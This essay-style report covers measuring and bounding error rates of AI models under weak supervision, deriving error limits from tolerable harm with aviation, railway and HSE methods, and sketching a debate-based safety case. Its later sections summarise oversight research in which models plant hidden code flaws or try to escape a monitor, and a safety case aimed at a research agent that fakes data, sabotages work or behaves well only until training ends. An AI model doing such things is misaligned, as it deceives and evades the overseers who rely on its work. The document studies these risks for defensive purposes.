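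The 3/n rule assumes that the checkers are always right. Suppose instead that they are wrong on 2% of cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the student's. Where there are two possible answers:

observed disagreement = e × (1 − c) + c × (1 − e)

Here e is the student's error rate and c is the checkers'. A perfect student disagrees with the checkers on 2% of cases, which would be scored as 60 mistakes in a test of 3,000. A student with a 0.1% error rate disagrees with them on 2.096%. To tell these two students apart, the developer would need nearly 60,000 cases and would have to know the checkers' error rate to well within a tenth of a percentage point, which would require a better answer key.

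If the student and the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, a low rate of disagreement is misleading. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a speaker has finished talking on the telephone, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and notes that a model scoring much higher would have to be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate comes from one person listening to 197 clips, and three of that person's answers were wrong. The best model scored 86%, so label errors weren't yet the main limit on its score.

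Wrong labels can also make a good model look bad. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well frontier language models decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. Their scores rose by ten points as researchers corrected the test labels. Once systems passed 90%, label errors largely determined their ranking.

One way to correct for fallible checkers is to send every case where they disagree with the student to a slower, more careful panel. In the test of 3,000 cases, the panel would have about 60 to examine, which is manageable, but it would never see the mistakes that the student and the first checkers share. In an earlier example, the supervisor approved 13 of the student's 16 mistakes, so the checkers should be different people from the supervisors, ideally with different training, and should answer before they see the student's answers.

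Several experts could also judge every case, with the majority view taken as the right answer. If each expert is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong on about 0.12% of cases, which is still too often to verify a limit of 0.1% directly. The majority of five is wrong on about 0.008%, but 3,000 cases would take 15,000 expert judgements. Independence is also doubtful, since a case that misleads one expert may well mislead the others.

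Cheaper signals, such as the verdicts of an automatic judge, can reduce the number of labels needed. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) tests methods that combine such signals with 50 to 200 labelled cases. In a test of Claude Haiku 3 on HellaSwag, the everyday inference questions, the best method had about the same average squared error with 50 labels as the labels alone had with 200. One of the other methods did worse than the labels alone. Saving three-quarters of the labels would help a lot in estimating an error rate of 10%, but much less with rare errors. If the student is wrong on 0.1% of cases, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing even one mistake, and the automatic judge may not recognise the mistakes outside the sample.

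### From easy questions to hard ones

Even where experts can't answer the hardest questions, they can answer easier ones. A developer could train a model on correct labels for easy questions and hope that it also does well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this with science questions, mathematics problems and general-knowledge trivia. For example, they trained a model on mathematics problems that took two or three steps to solve and tested it on problems that took six to eleven. Their score resembles PGR:

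supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

All three terms measure performance on hard questions. The lower endpoint is the performance of the same strong model without training on the task, whereas PGR uses that of a weaker supervisor. The score was usually between 70% and 100% across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and several definitions of difficulty. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Easy examples could be better than hard ones, which cost more to label and have more mistakes in their labels.

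This is good news for training, but the score, like PGR, doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The developer can't use the error rate on easy questions instead, because it would understate the error rate on harder ones. Performance fell on harder questions under all seven difficulty measures that Hase and colleagues used.

Later results are less encouraging about the training as well. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions from six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used a formula from educational testing:

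chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, then split each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. Hase and colleagues had already found signs of a decline at large gaps, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues also compared broad bands of easy and hard questions, which could hide changes that ten narrower groups reveal.

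The formula also implies that a model that is wrong on 5% of easy questions would be wrong on 28% of questions two units harder on this scale, so an easy test can understate the error on hard questions. A developer who knew how difficult the hard questions were could correct for this, but the difficulty scores are based on which models answered correctly, so they require an answer key.

Human judgements of difficulty are a poor substitute for difficulty measured on the models. Kordi and colleagues found that most of these judgements had little or no correlation with it. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a harder set. A question that looks easy to the person labelling it may be hard for the model, and vice versa.

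The results may also depend on whether the student writes solutions or judges them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a model finetuned to write mathematical solutions did worse when it moved from easy problems to hard ones, and also from hard to easy. According to Kordi and colleagues, the same work found that reward models, which judge solutions, can generalise from easy to hard. If that holds more widely, using easy cases to estimate error on hard ones is safer for a student that checks code than for one that writes it.

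To test whether error rates can be extrapolated, a developer could have experts label questions at several levels of difficulty, then use the results on the easier levels to predict the error rate at the hardest level the experts can manage. If the prediction fails, the developer has a good reason not to extrapolate further. A successful prediction would support a small step beyond the experts' ability, but the developer wouldn't know how large a step the real task requires.

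### Disagreement with the supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify conditions under which a student's disagreement with its supervisor guarantees an improvement of at least the same size. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as a risk score, and define both error and disagreement as an average squared difference. Their result is:

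student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

This is the inequality from the discussion of copied mistakes, without the leftover term. Besides the squared differences, it needs three assumptions.

- The student's possible scoring rules form a convex set, which means that if two rules are available to it, so is any blend of them. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a frozen model, but not generally when it changes the whole network.
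- The correct rule is one of those available to the student.
- Training finds the available rule that is closest to the supervisor's scores over all cases, not just over a sample.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

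For a small example, take a student that has to give two programs the same risk score. The supervisor scores them 0.9 and 0.5, so training gives the student the average, 0.7, for both. The disagreement is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The errors depend on the true risks:

| True risks | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |

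When the programs really are equally risky, the student's error is 0.04 lower than the supervisor's, as the result guarantees. But the student's error could be 0.01 or 0.16, and the developer can't tell which without knowing the supervisor's error. When the true risks are 0.9 and 0.5, the correct rule isn't available to the student, and training makes the student worse than its supervisor. The developer sees the same scores and the same disagreement in all of these cases.

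Charikar and colleagues also prove a more realistic version, in which the student can only approximate the correct rule and learns from a limited sample. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side. One grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve, so a best possible error of 0.01 adds a term on the order of 0.1. Others shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. If the student must be very accurate, these terms could easily be larger than the error the developer is trying to limit.

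In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's improvement over its supervisor closely matched the disagreement between them. The result helps to explain why students beat their supervisors, and they suggest using it to choose between supervisors. To calculate a limit on the student's error, though, a developer also needs the supervisor's error on the same cases. If the supervisors are people working on tasks they can't judge well, that error is just as hard to measure as the student's.

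### Predicting the shortfall from the models' representations

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) try to predict how far a student will fall short of its ceiling by using the internal activations of the student and its supervisor. A supervisor can only teach distinctions it can represent. If its activations are much the same for payment code and refund code, its labels can't reliably reflect a difference between them. A student that represents the difference could have learned it from correct labels, but may not learn it from the supervisor's labels.

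In rough outline, the researchers run the same unlabelled examples through both models and record how similar each model's activations are for every pair of examples. From these similarities, they extract the main patterns that each model represents, then measure the overlap between what the student represents and what the supervisor doesn't. A larger overlap predicts a larger shortfall.

This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues' finding that a student did better when it shared fewer features with its supervisor, but the two results concern different kinds of error. In the earlier example, the supervisor could represent the whole task and erred only because of noise in its training labels. Xue and colleagues' overlap concerns the parts of a task that a supervisor can't represent at all. A developer may face both kinds of error, and a supervisor that reduces one might increase the other.

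Xue and colleagues tested their measure on molecular predictions with 150 small transformers and on five language tasks with 52 language models. The measure correlated strongly with the students' performance. Computing it requires no labels for the task, so a developer could use it to choose between several possible supervisors for the same student.

Labels become necessary again when the developer wants an error rate. The actual shortfall depends on how much of the right answer lies in the overlap, and two tasks with the same overlap can differ in this. The shortfall also leaves out the ceiling's own mistakes. Xue and colleagues define it as the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling, and show that under favourable conditions:

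student's error ≈ shortfall + ceiling's error

In general, they can guarantee only that the square root of the student's error is no more than the sum of the square roots of the shortfall and the ceiling's error. If the shortfall is 0.04 and the ceiling's error is 0.01, adding them gives an approximate student error of 0.05, but the true error could be as high as 0.09. They point out that the shortfall would be nearly the whole error if the ceiling were almost perfect, which they consider plausible for a superhuman model. A developer would need correct answers to confirm that the ceiling was almost perfect.

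The method also requires the supervisor's activations, which researchers can record from a small language model but can't record in a comparable form from a human reviewer. It is therefore most useful where one AI model supervises another, and it can't directly predict what a student will learn from people.

### Extrapolating across a capability gap

Developers can measure how supervision performs at small gaps in ability and project the trend to larger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, do this with games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They rate the players with Elo, a system from chess that converts a difference in ratings into an expected result:

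chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers had many language models play each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They plotted these against a rough measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

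They expected a model's rating in each game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as its general ability increases, and level off when there is nothing left to improve. This three-part curve fitted a simple counting game well. For the four oversight games, they used the fitted curves to predict how often overseers would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points higher.

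| Game | Overseer's task | Trend as models become more able | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
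| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, opponents barely | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so the Debate figure is not as much better than the others as it looks. None of these figures is close to what a demanding use would require. To win 99.9% of the time under the Elo formula, an overseer would need a rating in the game about 1,200 points higher than its opponent's.

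The predictions already allow for nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game over opponents of equal general ability, and both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability. Across a general gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps do slightly worse than two. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an error at one step might make the next more or less likely to fail.

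The success rates are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the fitted lines continue straight, which is risky. In Backdoor Code, more able models did better at planting flaws mainly because more of their attempts worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of less able models. If that continues, the opponents' line should flatten once nearly all their attempts work, and the straight line would make oversight look worse than it will be. But if models later become better at hiding flaws, the straight line could be too optimistic. The researchers also had to prompt the models to misbehave, and the flaws the models planted were often obvious to people.

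Small errors in the lines change the predicted success rate considerably. A predicted success rate of 10% in a single game corresponds to a deficit of about 380 rating points. The overseer wins 16% of the time if the true deficit is 100 points smaller, and 6% of the time if it is 100 points larger.

These games measure whether an overseer defeats a hostile model, not the error rate of a student trained on weak labels. Burns and colleagues studied such students and found that PGR rose with the student's size on their language tasks but fell on chess. They could see this because they had the correct answers for both. A developer who can measure only smaller models and has no answer key for a new task would have to guess which trend that task will follow.

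## How is a maximum error rate derived from tolerable harm?

A developer who can measure a student's error rate still has to decide what rate is low enough. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power start by naming a harm and deciding how often they can tolerate it. They then trace how a faulty part could lead to that harm before setting a maximum failure rate for the part. They consider the part's current performance only after setting the limit, which makes it harder to choose a limit just because the part already meets it.

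### A worked example

Suppose a student reviews code, and the harm is a theft of customers' data through a flaw that the student approved. The company decides that it can tolerate one theft a year and expects to use the student a million times a year. Later checks catch most of the student's mistakes, but 10% escape, and 1% of those that escape lead to a theft. Then:

maximum error rate = tolerated harmful events / (uses × share of errors that escape × share of escaped errors that do harm)

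The maximum error rate is 1 / (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01), or 0.1%. At that rate, the model makes 1,000 mistakes a year, of which 100 escape and one leads to a theft.

The required-PGR formula converts this limit into a minimum PGR. If the supervisor's accuracy is 95% and the ceiling's is 99.95%, the student needs a PGR of about 0.99. If the ceiling's accuracy is only 99.8%, its error rate is twice the limit, so even a PGR of 1 is not enough.

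The first case leaves almost no room for measurement error. A student with a PGR of 0.98 would be wrong on about 0.15% of cases and cause three thefts every two years. Few PGR experiments could reliably distinguish 0.98 from 0.99.

The company also has to specify whether one theft a year is an average or a maximum. If thefts happen independently at an average rate of one a year, about a quarter of years will have two or more. A company that wants to be 95% sure of having no more than one in any given year needs an average of about 0.36 thefts a year, which lowers the error limit to 0.036%. If use of the same student grows to ten million cases a year, the original limit falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

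### From a missed runway sign to a limit on a neural network

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a full derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a camera films the way ahead and a neural network looks for No Entry signs, which mark restricted parts of the airport. The system warns the crew when the network finds one. The network learned from correct labels, but the same reasoning would apply to a weakly supervised student.

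1. Rate the harm. The pilot is still responsible for spotting the sign, and the system is there in case the pilot is distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing warning as minor, which allows it up to once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Divide the allowance. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause the event, and give each part a share of the permitted probability. The sign detector gets 4 in 10,000 per flight. The assessment halves this because it assumes that an average four-hour flight meets two signs, so the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
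3. Relate a missed sign to missed images. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. Solve for the error per image. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, then:

chance of missing the sign = sum, for k from 7 to 12, of (12 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

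This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, so the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images.

Machine-learning researchers measure a model's generalisation error, which is its average loss on new cases drawn from the conditions of use. Pai counts the loss as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers, and the generalisation error equals the probability that the model fails on a case (Pai's Theorem 1). A limit from a safety assessment can therefore serve directly as a limit on generalisation error, and here that limit is 0.124.

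Nobody can measure the generalisation error exactly, because nobody knows the true frequency of each kind of scene. Pai therefore sets a slightly stricter limit for the test, allowing the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of test images that contain one. This means a recall (the share of signs a detector finds) of at least 0.9. The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 leaves some room for test error. By one cautious formula, the test would need about 26,000 independent images.

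A student can have a low overall error rate without ever finding anything, like the program that always answered "no melanoma". If one piece of code in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, a student that approves everything meets the 0.1% limit with a recall of zero.

The vote over 12 images makes up for a miss rate of 10% per image, which sounds high for a safety system. If the limit on missed signs were a thousand times stricter, the same formula would still allow the network to miss 4.4% of images. The formula allows such high rates because it assumes that the images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they aren't, since they show the same sign from slightly different distances.

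Suppose the network misses faded signs in every image and never misses any others. If 10% of signs are faded, its recall is the required 0.9, but it fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. In a milder case, the network misses 1% of signs in half their images and the other 99% in 9.6% of theirs. Recall is still 0.9, but the detector misses signs about 20 times as often as the limit allows.

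Pai replies that the assumption helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must not reuse it to show that the system meets them. They have to test the complete detector on realistic image sequences against every requirement, including the original 2 in 10,000. This is a fair answer, but it means that a recall of 0.9 doesn't by itself show that the detector is safe enough. Showing that would require a test on whole approaches, with about 15,000 of them completed without a miss by the 3/n rule.

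The derived limit also depends on the formula. Pai adapts a safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, who used a different approximation. With a threshold of 5 detections, they allowed the network to miss 19% of images. By Pai's formula, a network with that threshold and miss rate would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit. Pai leaves out false alarms and signs that look like No Entry signs, and says the requirements are therefore too optimistic.

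### Who decides what is tolerable

Neither derivation includes a source for its starting number. In established industries, that number usually comes from a published risk limit, a duty to keep reducing risk, or a comparison with something people already accept.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published some of the best-known limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in most circumstances, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper limits derive from a document on nuclear power stations that HSE first published in 1988.

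To use such a limit, a developer has to know how many people share the risk. If a model's errors cause one death a year among a million equally exposed people, each faces a risk of 1 in a million. If the one death a year is among 500 equally exposed workers, each faces a risk of 1 in 500, twice the limit for workers. A limit on individual risk is also not enough by itself, because a million members of the public could each be just within the limit of 1 in 10,000 while 100 of them died every year.

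For this reason, HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam, so applying it unchanged to AI would be hard to defend.

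Aviation sets limits by severity. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft systems, gives these approximate maximum probabilities:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
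| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure combines an accident record, a target for improvement and a round number assumed for how many things can go wrong. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and roughly a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. The industry decided to aim for less than one system-related accident per 10 million hours, down from four. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the remaining step, which divides this target among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The result is one in a billion hours for each condition. An AI developer could copy this method,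 but would need an accident record to start from.

A published limit is only the most that a regulator will tolerate. British law also expects employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million is plainly disproportionate if it saves five staff from bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

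In the code example, suppose a second reviewer would catch half of the mistakes that now escape, preventing one theft every two years. If a theft does £100,000 of damage, the reviewer saves £50,000 a year on average. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a reviewer who costs £60,000 a year. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to hire the reviewer even though the student already meets the 0.1% limit, because £60,000 is hardly grossly disproportionate to £50,000. HSE gives no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and accepts that some harm will still occur after an employer has done everything reasonable.

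A company can avoid choosing a number from scratch by comparing a new system with an existing one. The European Commission's (2013) railway rules let a company show that a new system is at least as safe as a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval. It must also have similar functions to the new system and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. A company can instead follow a recognised code of practice or estimate the risk directly.

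If a student replaces human reviewers, its developer could try the same argument and require it to let through no more harmful flaws than the reviewers did. The conditions on the reference system make this difficult. A reviewer who handles 1,000 pieces of code a year and a model that handles a million may make mistakes at the same rate, but the model will make a thousand times as many. People may also have used the reviewer's verdict as one opinion among several, but may accept the model's without checking it. And on tasks that people can't judge well, which are the ones weak supervision is meant for, there may be no human record good enough to be acceptable.

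### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems have published many thresholds, but few start from a tolerable frequency of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established standards usually define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, while frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance.

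*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The paper says developers should expect to revise these thresholds as AI and the society around it change. Developers can use such a threshold to judge when a model has become dangerous in the wrong hands, but not to set the error limit for a student that reviews code, because a student that can't help an attacker at all may still approve too many flaws.

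*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds, which state likelihood and severity, specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. A tolerance of one theft a year would meet this standard if the company also defined what counts as a theft and how evaluators should estimate the rate.

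Some published tolerances are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies, and one company gets 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That company counts harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it attaches no probability to any specific risk. Without a tolerated frequency, nobody can do even the first division in the worked example.

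### Checks that miss the same mistakes

The worked example assumes that 10% of the student's mistakes escape later checks. If the company got that figure by testing reviewers on a random sample of flawed code, it may not apply to the flaws the student misses. In the earlier example of copied mistakes, the supervisor approved 13 of the student's 16 errors. If the same share escaped here, the maximum error rate would fall from 0.1% to about 0.012%.

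Adding a second check may not help much, because it may miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an automatic scanner and a human reviewer each miss 10% of the student's mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of mistakes get past both, and the student's error limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If they miss the same mistakes, 10% still get through and the limit stays at 0.1%. A company that multiplies the two miss rates without testing the checks together could accept a student with ten times the error rate it should allow.

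In its aviation guidance, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If an AI developer followed the same rule, a student and a reviewer with the same training would count as one safeguard.

A developer can measure the escape rate on the student's own mistakes, but experts have to find those mistakes first. It is easier to assume that every mistake escapes the checks until someone has measured them, which sets the limit at 0.01%. That limit is safe but hard to meet, because even a model at the 99.95% ceiling would be wrong five times too often.

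### Harms that nobody listed

A derivation covers only the harms that someone thought of. Pai had to leave out several ways the braking system could go wrong, even though it has only one camera, one kind of sign and one warning to give. A general-purpose language model has no fixed job. Employees who use it to review code may start asking it whether a contract is safe to sign, and a wrong answer leads to a different harm, with different checks or none.

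HSE calls this problem ignorance, as distinct from uncertainty about a hazard already identified, and describes it as a well-recognised weakness of risk assessment. Its remedy is to involve people from many disciplines and publish the reasoning early so that outsiders can spot what is missing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that complete risk models are extremely difficult to develop, and recommends starting with a limited set of scenarios. That is practical, but the total risk is at least as high as the risk from those scenarios, so an error limit derived from them alone is too generous.

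A company can hold back part of the tolerated harm for whatever it has missed. If it reserves half of its one theft a year, or the equivalent in other losses, the error limit falls to 0.05%. Under a related precaution in the railway rules, hazards that experts consider too small to analyse must together stay within a defined proportion of the overall risk. But railway engineers know which small hazards they are setting aside, whereas a company can only guess how much to reserve for unknown harms. Reserving nothing would also be a guess, and probably a worse one.

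Restricting the use is more reliable. The company could let the student review only one product's code, with no access to other systems and no way for staff to ask it anything else. Engineers then have a realistic chance of listing what can go wrong. But the company gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive, and the error limit stops applying as soon as someone widens the use.

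### Probabilities without a failure record

Even for a harm on the list, the company may have no good evidence for its estimates. It can know that 1% of escaped mistakes lead to a theft only if many mistakes have escaped and someone has tracked what happened. At the tolerated rate, the company in the example would have about 100 escaped mistakes and one theft a year, so a full year of use would provide little evidence about whether the true share is 1% or 3%.

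One response is to replace each estimate with a range. The table is still based on a million uses and one tolerated theft, with a supervisor accuracy of 95% and a ceiling of 99.95%.

| Assumptions | Mistakes that escape | Escaped mistakes that do harm | Maximum error rate | Required PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Original | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 0.007% | 1.01 |

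The maximum error rate varies 150-fold between the hopeful and cautious assumptions. A student that recovers 81% of the gap is good enough under the hopeful ones, but even the ceiling isn't under the cautious ones. The railway rules require an explicit risk estimate to be accurate enough that minor changes in its assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements. The original row is already fragile by that standard, because the required PGR rises from 0.99 to exactly 1 if 2% of escaped mistakes do harm instead of 1%.

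A range still helps if the student's error rate falls clearly outside it. A student that is wrong on 4% of cases fails on all three rows, so the company doesn't need to settle which is right. If the student is wrong on 0.3% of cases, the company has to find out more about escapes and thefts before it can decide.

Where the harm could be serious and the evidence is too poor for an estimate, HSE recommends building credible scenarios and assuming the worst about them. For example, a regulator can assume that exposure to a suspected carcinogen will cause cancer and control the chemical accordingly. For the student, this would mean assuming that every escaped mistake leads to a theft, which lowers the limit from 0.1% to 0.001%. HSE also reports the objection that worst cases may bear little resemblance to reality and can lead to precautions whose cost is far out of proportion to the risk.

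Regulators sometimes require specific safeguards when they can't calculate a probability. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the odds. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. An AI developer could similarly require a second person to approve any change to payment code, even if the student approves it. Such a rule reduces harm even when no one knows how often the student errs, but it doesn't produce a maximum error rate.

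A more basic doubt is whether engineers should assign failure probabilities to software at all, since a program with a mistake in it fails every time it receives the relevant input, not at random as a worn part does. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineers use measured random failures to judge hardware, but for software they apply more rigorous development methods as the required level of safety rises. Aviation does much the same, and its software guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities.

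Pai answers that the inputs vary even if the model doesn't. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, but images arrive with certain frequencies, so its wrong answers do too. This seems right, and it would apply equally to a student that reviews code. It also means that the probability holds only for one pattern of use. If programmers start submitting a different kind of code, the student's failure rate can change suddenly even though the student hasn't changed.

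HSE warns that numerical risk estimates can be misleading when used alone, and the FAA says that meeting its probability guidelines is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

A developer can also change how the student is used so that less depends on the uncertain numbers. Suppose the company lets the student approve only code that engineers can withdraw within minutes and that never touches customers' data directly. If this cuts the share of escaped mistakes that do harm from 1% to 0.1%, the student may be wrong on 1% of cases. With the 95% supervisor and the 99.8% ceiling, the required PGR is now 0.83, whereas before even a PGR of 1 was not enough. The 0.1% is also an estimate, but the company can test much of it by deliberately releasing harmless faults and timing how long engineers take to withdraw them.

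## When does a safety case accept a model that still makes errors?

A developer who limits what a model can do may be able to accept some of its mistakes. The safety case then has to show that mistakes will stay rare and that the remaining ones can't add up to serious harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) outline such an argument for a system somewhat more capable than people. Much of it depends on unfinished research, and they don't think a developer could make a strong case from it today. They explain where an error limit could come from and how a developer might keep a model within it.

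Buhl and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it a question that would take a person one to two weeks to answer. The agent works on it for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. A second copy of the model, called the oracle, advises developers but can't run code. Of the possible harms, Buhl and colleagues consider sabotage in most detail, where the agent fakes data or puts false claims in its paper.

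### Training by debate

People can't quickly check two weeks' worth of research by a system more capable than they are, so ordinary human feedback might reward wrong answers. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because a capable opponent should expose a false claim.

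The judge can rule on one part of the argument without following the rest. If the debaters disagree about whether a program is safe, they might narrow the disagreement to one function, then to one line. The judge, still a weak supervisor, then rules only on that line, which is a much easier question. Because training needs so many rulings, Buhl and colleagues assume that a model imitating human judges will make them.

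They specifically mean prover-estimator debate, in which one model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each.

### The four claims

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better by playing differently.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
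3. During use, continued training keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A model with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues give no values for ε′ or ε, and their argument doesn't use PGR.

The error limit comes from the second claim. The developer can't measure it directly because nobody has a set of correct answers to check the agent's research against. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a procedure, far too long to run, in which someone writes out every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. They expect this procedure to answer most questions correctly. If researchers can prove that good debaters reach nearly the same answers, they can derive the limit without thousands of expert labels. The limit is then only as reliable as the assumptions behind the proof.

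The third claim requires the company to keep training the model for as long as the model is in use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, as in the original training, and the company retrains the model at regular intervals. If developers start asking a new kind of question and the model does badly, retraining should correct this. Continued training should also help with a model that would behave well only until training ended.

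Under an ordinary acceptance threshold, a developer tests a finished model and then uses it. Here, the company accepts the model only on the condition that it keeps training the model to correct its errors. If it stopped retraining to save money, it would lose its grounds for the third claim, even though the model hadn't changed. Retraining can also make the model more capable, which Buhl and colleagues recognise as a problem, because a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to do serious damage.

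### From an error rate to a limit on harm

The argument for retraining comes from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). It calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious.

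To put this formally, suppose the system makes T decisions. Let k be the delay before training can take a decision into account, counted in decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. If the training objective is perfect, Christiano argues that the total loss compared with a well-behaved system should be no more than about

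ρ × k × √T

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls over time. The total equals the sum of the improvements from replacing the system's decisions with good ones, one at a time, and a standard result about learning from a stream of examples limits that sum.

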